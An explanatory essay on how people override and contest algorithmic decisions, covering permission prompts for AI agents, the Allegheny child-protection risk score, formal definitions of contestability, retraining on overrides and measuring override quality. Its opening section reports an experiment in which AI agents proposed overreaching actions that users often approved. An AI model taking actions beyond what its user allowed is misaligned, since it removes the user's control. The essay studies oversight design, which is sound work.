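The people who decided on every action took about 8 seconds for each. At that speed, an agent that asked permission 200 times a day would take 26 minutes of its user's time. If only two of the 200 actions overreached, the user could approve everything without reading and still be right 99% of the time. On most days nothing bad would happen, so the user would have little reason to stop. A user who receives too many harmless requests learns to approve them, much as nurses learn to dismiss frequent alerts,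 and this habit can become a form of automation bias.

The experiment does not demonstrate this effect. The group with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreaching actions, but 18 decisions in under two and a half minutes are too few to show what happens after months of use. Participants also had frequent reminders to pay attention, because more than a third of the proposed actions were overreaches. Even so, the people who decided on every action approved about 73% of all requests. Users could reasonably approve a much higher share of requests from a real agent that rarely oversteps, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether they are reading the requests.

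Letting a model screen the requests reduces their number, but users still have to pay attention to the ones that remain. Yan's participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, which should have made them cautious, but they still approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

### Weak control over the future, constant control over the present

A viewer can reject a video in a second or two, but the click has an uncertain effect on what YouTube recommends next week. A user who refuses an agent's request stops that action, but the agent may ask again an hour later. To have a lasting effect with little effort, both would need to set a rule that the software reliably follows. YouTube says it deliberately does not let people filter out whole topics. Yan's participants could set such rules for an agent, but mostly chose to keep deciding case by case.

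Narrower rules might suit both groups better. A viewer could exclude graphic footage while still seeing news of the war, and an agent's user could allow messages to her roommate but still be asked about messages to strangers. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after a user makes the same decision several times. Nobody in the experiment tried this, and a rule learned from careless approvals would keep allowing actions the user had not properly considered.

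People's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have. Many people Mozilla surveyed thought the buttons changed nothing, but Mozilla's experiment found that they had some effect. Users surveyed by Liu and colleagues rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", the reverse of what the simulation found. Yan's participants felt highly in control under all three systems, including the one in which most of the overreaching actions went ahead.

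## What an override mechanism needs

A screener at the Allegheny child protection hotline saw a high risk score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues report that the workers saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score.

That settled the referral, but an override by itself leaves the father in the calculation. The next call about the child could produce the same high score, and the next screener might not know about him. Another screener described a mother who had no history with the agency. Her report became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, because he had children with other people who had long histories.

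### Seeing and checking the inputs

To dispute a score, a user needs to see what produced it. The Allegheny tool displayed only a number, so the screener had to infer that the father was the cause. Workers sometimes tested such guesses by running the tool with and without a relative. If the score fell from 18 to 9 without the father, his records mattered. A worker who cannot see the inputs may reject a score for the wrong reason, such as blaming the father when reports about the mother did more to raise it.

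The display also has to be specific. One screener wanted to see the top three influences on a score, but "parent's criminal record" would not show which parent. A list of the people whose records counted, and how much each added to the score, would have exposed the problem at once. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes a similar point about Aisha, an imaginary mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its figures on her debts are out of date. An explanation of the rejection helps her find the error only if it mentions her debts. Asking her to check the bank's record is easier and more reliable.

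The screener also needs information from outside the tool. A jail record can confirm where the father is, but not that he never phones or sends friends to the house. The mother may know whether he does, though she may have reasons to hide it. If the agency replaced the phone call and the files with a summary generated by the tool, the screener could see the father on the list but couldn't tell that he didn't belong there.

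### Correcting the input or rejecting the output

The remedy depends on the kind of mistake. If the database wrongly lists the father as living with the child, the screener should correct the entry and run the tool again. But if the tool counts every parent named in a referral, wherever they live, the input is accurate and the tool is missing a fact that matters. Deleting the father would falsify the file, so the screener should keep him in it and reject the score, or enter "no contact" in a separate field if there is one.

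A mechanism therefore needs to let the screener both correct the inputs and reject the score. If she can only accept or reject the score, she loses whatever useful information it still contains. A score that falls from 18 to 16 when the father is removed may still be a reason to investigate, while one that falls to 4 probably isn't. If she can only correct inputs, she can't account for a relevant fact that has no field, as with the feuding parents who reported each other.

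### Acting in time and recording the reason

The correction has to reach the supervisor before the final decision. If it goes into a queue for monthly data cleaning, an investigator may visit the family before anyone reads it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can challenge a system in real time if it acts faster than people can react, as trading software does. Hotline staff have more time, so when a correction arrives late there, the fault is in how the work is organised.

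The screener should also record why she disagreed. Otherwise a developer reading the file later will see that someone rejected a score of 18, but not whether the reason was an absent father, a custody dispute or a mistake. Allegheny asked for a written explanation when a supervisor overrode a flag, and Kawakami and colleagues suggest that some workers may have agreed with scores partly to avoid this work. A short menu with options such as "person has no contact with the child", plus space for a comment, would take seconds to fill in.

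The county's designers wanted writing a reason to make people think, and choosing one from a quick menu would prompt less thought. Instead of using a menu, the agency could keep the written reasons and also ask for one after a random one in ten agreements, so that disagreeing is not the only choice that takes extra time.

### Getting an answer and a lasting fix

Somebody then has to reply to the screener, ideally explaining whether the father's records had raised the score, and what the county would change or why it would change nothing. One Allegheny worker complained that "the input does not feel like a two-way street". When replies only defend the tool, people stop reporting problems, and the developers may assume that users are satisfied.

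Such replies are common enough elsewhere that researchers have listed them as tactics. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 public disputes over AI and found that institutions responded in six main ways, including justifying the algorithm, restricting people's ability to contest it, and making small concessions or delaying. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their study cannot show how often institutions respond to ordinary complaints in the same ways. They also advise people who win a concession to keep up the pressure until the institution has carried it out.

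It may not be obvious who should reply to the screener's report. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, call this the "many hands problem". Several organisations contribute to a system, and each can point to another when something goes wrong. The father's record might come from a court, while the county runs the tool and the tool's developers chose to count him. The screener needs one named contact who must pass her report on and tell her the result.

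The last step is to fix the error for later cases. Correcting this child's file would help only this child, and the same father may appear in referrals about his other children. Adding a field that records a parent's contact with the child would help many families. But a correction can go out of date. If the father leaves jail and moves in, a permanent instruction to ignore him would hide a possible danger, so the entry should expire or prompt a new check when he is released.

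### How wide should the definition be?

Researchers disagree about how much of this process counts as contestability. Balayn and colleagues take a very wide view, in which contestable AI is open to dispute and intervention throughout its life. On this view, a control for rejecting scores and a channel for requesting human review are not enough. Developers should also let affected people argue about the design before the system is built, test it with users, monitor it after launch and allow outside scrutiny. Balayn and colleagues also ask whether protests against data centres are part of the subject.

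Moreira and colleagues also use a broad definition, which covers influence on future decisions as well as present ones, and they express it formally. A system passes their system-level test if

for every stakeholder *s*, there is some input *x* for which a challenge to the decision succeeds

where success can mean a corrected decision or a change to the system, such as a new model or an audit. This is a low bar, because each stakeholder needs only one case that he or she could win. Their test for explanations is stricter, since every decision must come with an explanation that every stakeholder is able to act on. They combine the two tests as follows:

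contestability = α × (explanation test) + β × (system test) + γ × (lowest success rate of any stakeholder)

The evaluator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Using the lowest success rate is sensible because an average could hide the fact that parents win 5% of their disputes while supervisors win 90%. However, the formula does not account for whether the challenges deserved to succeed, so an agency could raise its score by granting every request.

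Moreira and colleagues also offer a questionnaire for rating a system on eight properties, including traceability, ease of contestation and protection against retaliation. Organisations fill it in themselves, so Allegheny could have claimed credit for its comment field even though some workers had stopped using it.

Freiesleben and colleagues consider that definition too broad for their purpose and define contestability only as grounds for reversing a decision. Suppose *y* is 1 if a child will enter foster care and 0 otherwise, and the agency investigates when the risk is above a threshold τ. Their definitions compare three decisions:

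- the normatively correct decision, *d*\* = *y*, which matches what is actually true
- the epistemically correct decision, *d*(*x*), which is 1 if the true probability *p*(*x*) is above τ, given the person's true features *x*
- the actual decision, *d̂*(*x̃*), which is 1 if the model's estimate *p̂*(*x̃*) is above τ, given the recorded features *x̃*

A decision is *normatively contestable* if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*\*, and *epistemically contestable* if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*). It is only *somewhere contestable* if the model decides wrongly for some case close to this one.

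Suppose the threshold is 30% and the model estimates a risk of 38% with the father's records and 22% without them. If the database wrongly places him in the home, and the agency accepts that its model is otherwise sound, the decision is epistemically contestable and the agency should reverse it. An explanation that the family would have fallen below the threshold with one fewer earlier report gives much weaker grounds for a challenge. The screener may find it odd that one report matters so much, but that can show at most that the model makes an error somewhere among similar families.

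Disagreement between models is another reason for reversal. If the county trained ten equally good models and seven flagged the family, at least three must be wrong, whatever the right answer is, so a model picked at random would have at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this family. But this argument assumes the inputs are correct. If all ten models count the same absent father, they may all make the same mistake.

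If the model doesn't account for the father's absence, that fact is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. They prove that, for ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A real screener may give the new fact too much weight, so the proof supports letting her present the evidence more strongly than it supports letting that evidence decide the case.

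*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability even more narrowly, as giving the person subject to a decision information that supports a demand to revoke it, or at least to review, correct or rerun it. The paper objects that broad definitions mix the question of whether an institution should use a model at all with the question of whether the model got one person wrong, even though the two need different evidence. An example of the first is whether a tool should ever count absent fathers, and of the second, whether it should have counted a particular absent father.

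The distinction is useful, but the narrow definition fits the hotline poorly. It is meant for laypeople disputing fully automated decisions, whereas a screener is a professional who can reject the score without persuading a bank or a court. It also leaves out what happens after the decision changes. If ten screeners each report an absent father, their disputes together become evidence about the tool's design. A narrow definition is better for judging a single dispute, but an agency that relied on it alone could reverse every wrong score without ever repairing the tool.

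Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people test a model with different inputs, much as Allegheny's workers did by removing relatives. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* does too. It also recommends providing case workers to help people choose what to test, and limiting the number of tests, because someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer private data. A hotline screener already has the expertise to choose what to test, but an agency would still need to log her tests and stop her from trying different inputs until she got the score she wanted.

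### What overrides can teach a model

Once an agency has thousands of overrides, it may want to train the tool on them. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for software that recommends treatments for chronic illness. They work for Altitude, the company that developed the method in its own operations, and have not yet published a validation. They distinguish five reasons for an override, each calling for a different response. The hotline examples in the table are illustrations.

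| Reason | What should change | Hotline example |
|---|---|---|
| The user has information the tool lacks | The tool's data | The father has no contact with the child |
| The user judges the same information differently | The model | The screener gives old reports less weight |
| The user agrees but cannot act now | Nothing | No investigator is free today |
| A rule takes priority | The tool's record of local rules | State law requires an investigation |
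| The user lacks skill or confidence | Support for the user | A new screener is unsure how to assess an injury |

A developer who treated all five as evidence that the model was wrong would train it to reproduce the users' limitations. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias* and give the example of a recommended heart failure drug. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist because they have never started a patient on the drug, a model trained on their choices will stop recommending it.

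Their remedy is to give more weight to capable users. For a recommendation *r* and the user's alternative *a*, they model the probability that the user prefers the alternative as

P(*a* over *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [value of *a* − value of *r*]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and κ is the user's capability in that field, from 0 to 1. A larger β means that a user's choices should follow the true values more closely and that those choices count more in training.

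This corrects the mistake in the heart drug example only if β₁ is large enough relative to β₀. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 have 0.9. In a simple vote weighted by β, the 15 win only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀. Otherwise, the model still learns the majority's mistake.

Estimating capability is harder still. Singh and colleagues' method rates users by how well the current model predicts their decisions. If a screener often knows which fathers have contact with their children, a model without that information would predict her decisions poorly. She could get a low rating, and her most valuable overrides would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. They add that this needs careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors override a recommendation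 may already differ from the others.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect analysis cannot use outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines this problem with 83,311 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014. The data show whether children whose referrals staff screened in entered foster care within 730 days, but nobody knows what an investigation would have led to for the other children.

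Good overrides can make a retrained model worse. Suppose 100 referrals involve a father in jail. Screeners dismiss 80 because the father has no contact with the child, and they investigate the other 20. Ten of those 20 children enter foster care. A model trained only on the investigated families would estimate a 50% risk of foster care when a father is in jail. If investigating the other 80 would have led to two more placements, the true risk for all 100 is 12%. Counting every dismissed referral as safe would instead make the model underestimate the risk, because it would learn to miss the same children the screeners missed.

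In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose a model that learns from experts' decisions where it infers that the experts are consistent, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. On child maltreatment hotline data, this significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the experts recognised but the usual outcome measure did not fully capture.

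The method would probably not help the jailed father's family. Families with and without contact look the same in the data, so screeners who correctly treat them differently would appear inconsistent. Experts can also be consistently wrong, especially if they all had the same training.

Retraining can also remove the evidence of its mistakes. Singh and colleagues describe an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Their overrides teach the software to suggest fewer referrals, which leaves fewer suggestions to override. The override rate falls, so the software seems to be improving while the patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring what a system has stopped recommending and testing some of those recommendations on cases held back from training.

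Alibaba could learn safely from its packers' overrides because it tested the redesign in a randomised trial and measured packing time. A hotline cannot investigate families at random, because an investigation burdens them. It could instead ask a second screener to review a random sample of referrals without seeing the score or the first decision, and follow all the children through hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did.

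### Who may see the override record

To be useful for repairs, an override record would hold the score, the inputs at that moment, the decision, the reason, the time and any later outcome. For Singh and colleagues' method, it would also need to identify the user, because the model estimates each person's capability. They suggest that supervisors could see a more detailed version of these estimates, in which case a system meant to learn from staff would also be used to evaluate them.

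This is risky, because Allegheny's workers already felt pressure not to override flags too often. If they also expected a capability rating, few would choose "I was not confident" from a menu of reasons, and the developers would lose the information they need to tell whether the problem lies with the user or the model. In their own study, Kawakami and colleagues removed even the coded identities from some sensitive quotes so that the agency could not recognise the speakers.

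An agency could protect workers in several ways.

| Method | How it works | What the agency loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Managers see totals by type of case | It cannot find a worker who needs help | Small groups can reveal individuals |
| Separation of duties | The team that repairs the tool has no role in appraisals, and managers do not get its records | Follow-up is slower and takes more staff | Colleagues may talk |
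| Access limits | Staff open named records only for a stated purpose, and the system logs each look | Urgent inquiries take longer | The list of purposes may grow |

Aggregation alone would give supervisors little privacy in an office as small as the hotline. If four supervisors made 30 overrides in a month, a manager who knows that three of them made eight in total can work out that the fourth made 22. Totals also hide the difference between a supervisor who catches many errors and one who ignores the tool.

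Separation of duties preserves more detail. Developers could see that the same user, identified only by a code, had reported five absent fathers, and could ask her for more information through an intermediary without telling her manager. In a small office, though, shift times or a distinctive comment may identify her. When someone needs a name, such as after a child dies following an override, access limits restrict who can see it.

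The best arrangement would probably give managers totals and developers coded records, and release named records only after a serious incident or at the worker's request. The Right to Override Act would similarly restrict sharing of data that identifies a professional. But rules about access can't remove the pressure on workers if managers still treat a high number of overrides as a sign of disobedience.

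### Measuring whether it works

The override rate, the share of outputs that users reject, is the easiest number for managers to get. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Such rates could mean that the alerts were bad, or that the clinicians were tired or unable to do what the alerts recommended. A low rate is just as ambiguous, since the tool could be accurate or staff could be afraid to override it.

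Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 yes/no outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Corrective overrides | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Share of the tool's errors caught | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after overrides | 40 | 160 | 80 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A removes most of the tool's errors, while B adds more errors than it removes. Office C never overrides a correct output, yet it ends up with twice as many wrong decisions as A because it misses most of the tool's errors. An agency therefore needs to know what share of overrides correct an error and what share of the tool's errors users catch.

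The second figure requires checking outputs that users accepted, which agencies have little reason to do unless they plan for it. Suppose reviewers examine all 100 overrides in an office and find that 60 were corrective. They also check 90 of the 900 accepted outputs and find four errors, which suggests about 40 errors in all 900. The users would then have caught 60 of about 100 errors. Because this estimate is based on only four observed errors, the true number of missed errors could plausibly range from about 10 to 100, which would put the share caught between 38% and 86%. The agency would have to check more accepted outputs before comparing teams or years.

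Reviewers also need a standard for what counts as an error. Kawakami and colleagues recommend developing measures of decision quality with the workers, who may notice when a measure rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, if the hotline counted an override as wrong whenever the child later entered foster care, screeners would have a reason to investigate more families to protect themselves.

Other measures would test the later steps. The county could record how long screeners wait for a reply, how many reports lead to a change, and how often a corrected error returns. An anonymous survey could ask workers how often they had followed a score against their own judgment, since those cases do not appear in the override record. The county could also add an absent father to some closed referrals, use them as practice cases, and count how many screeners notice. Screeners may look harder when they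 know it is a test, so the results may overstate how often they would notice in real cases, but no family would be at risk if they missed him.
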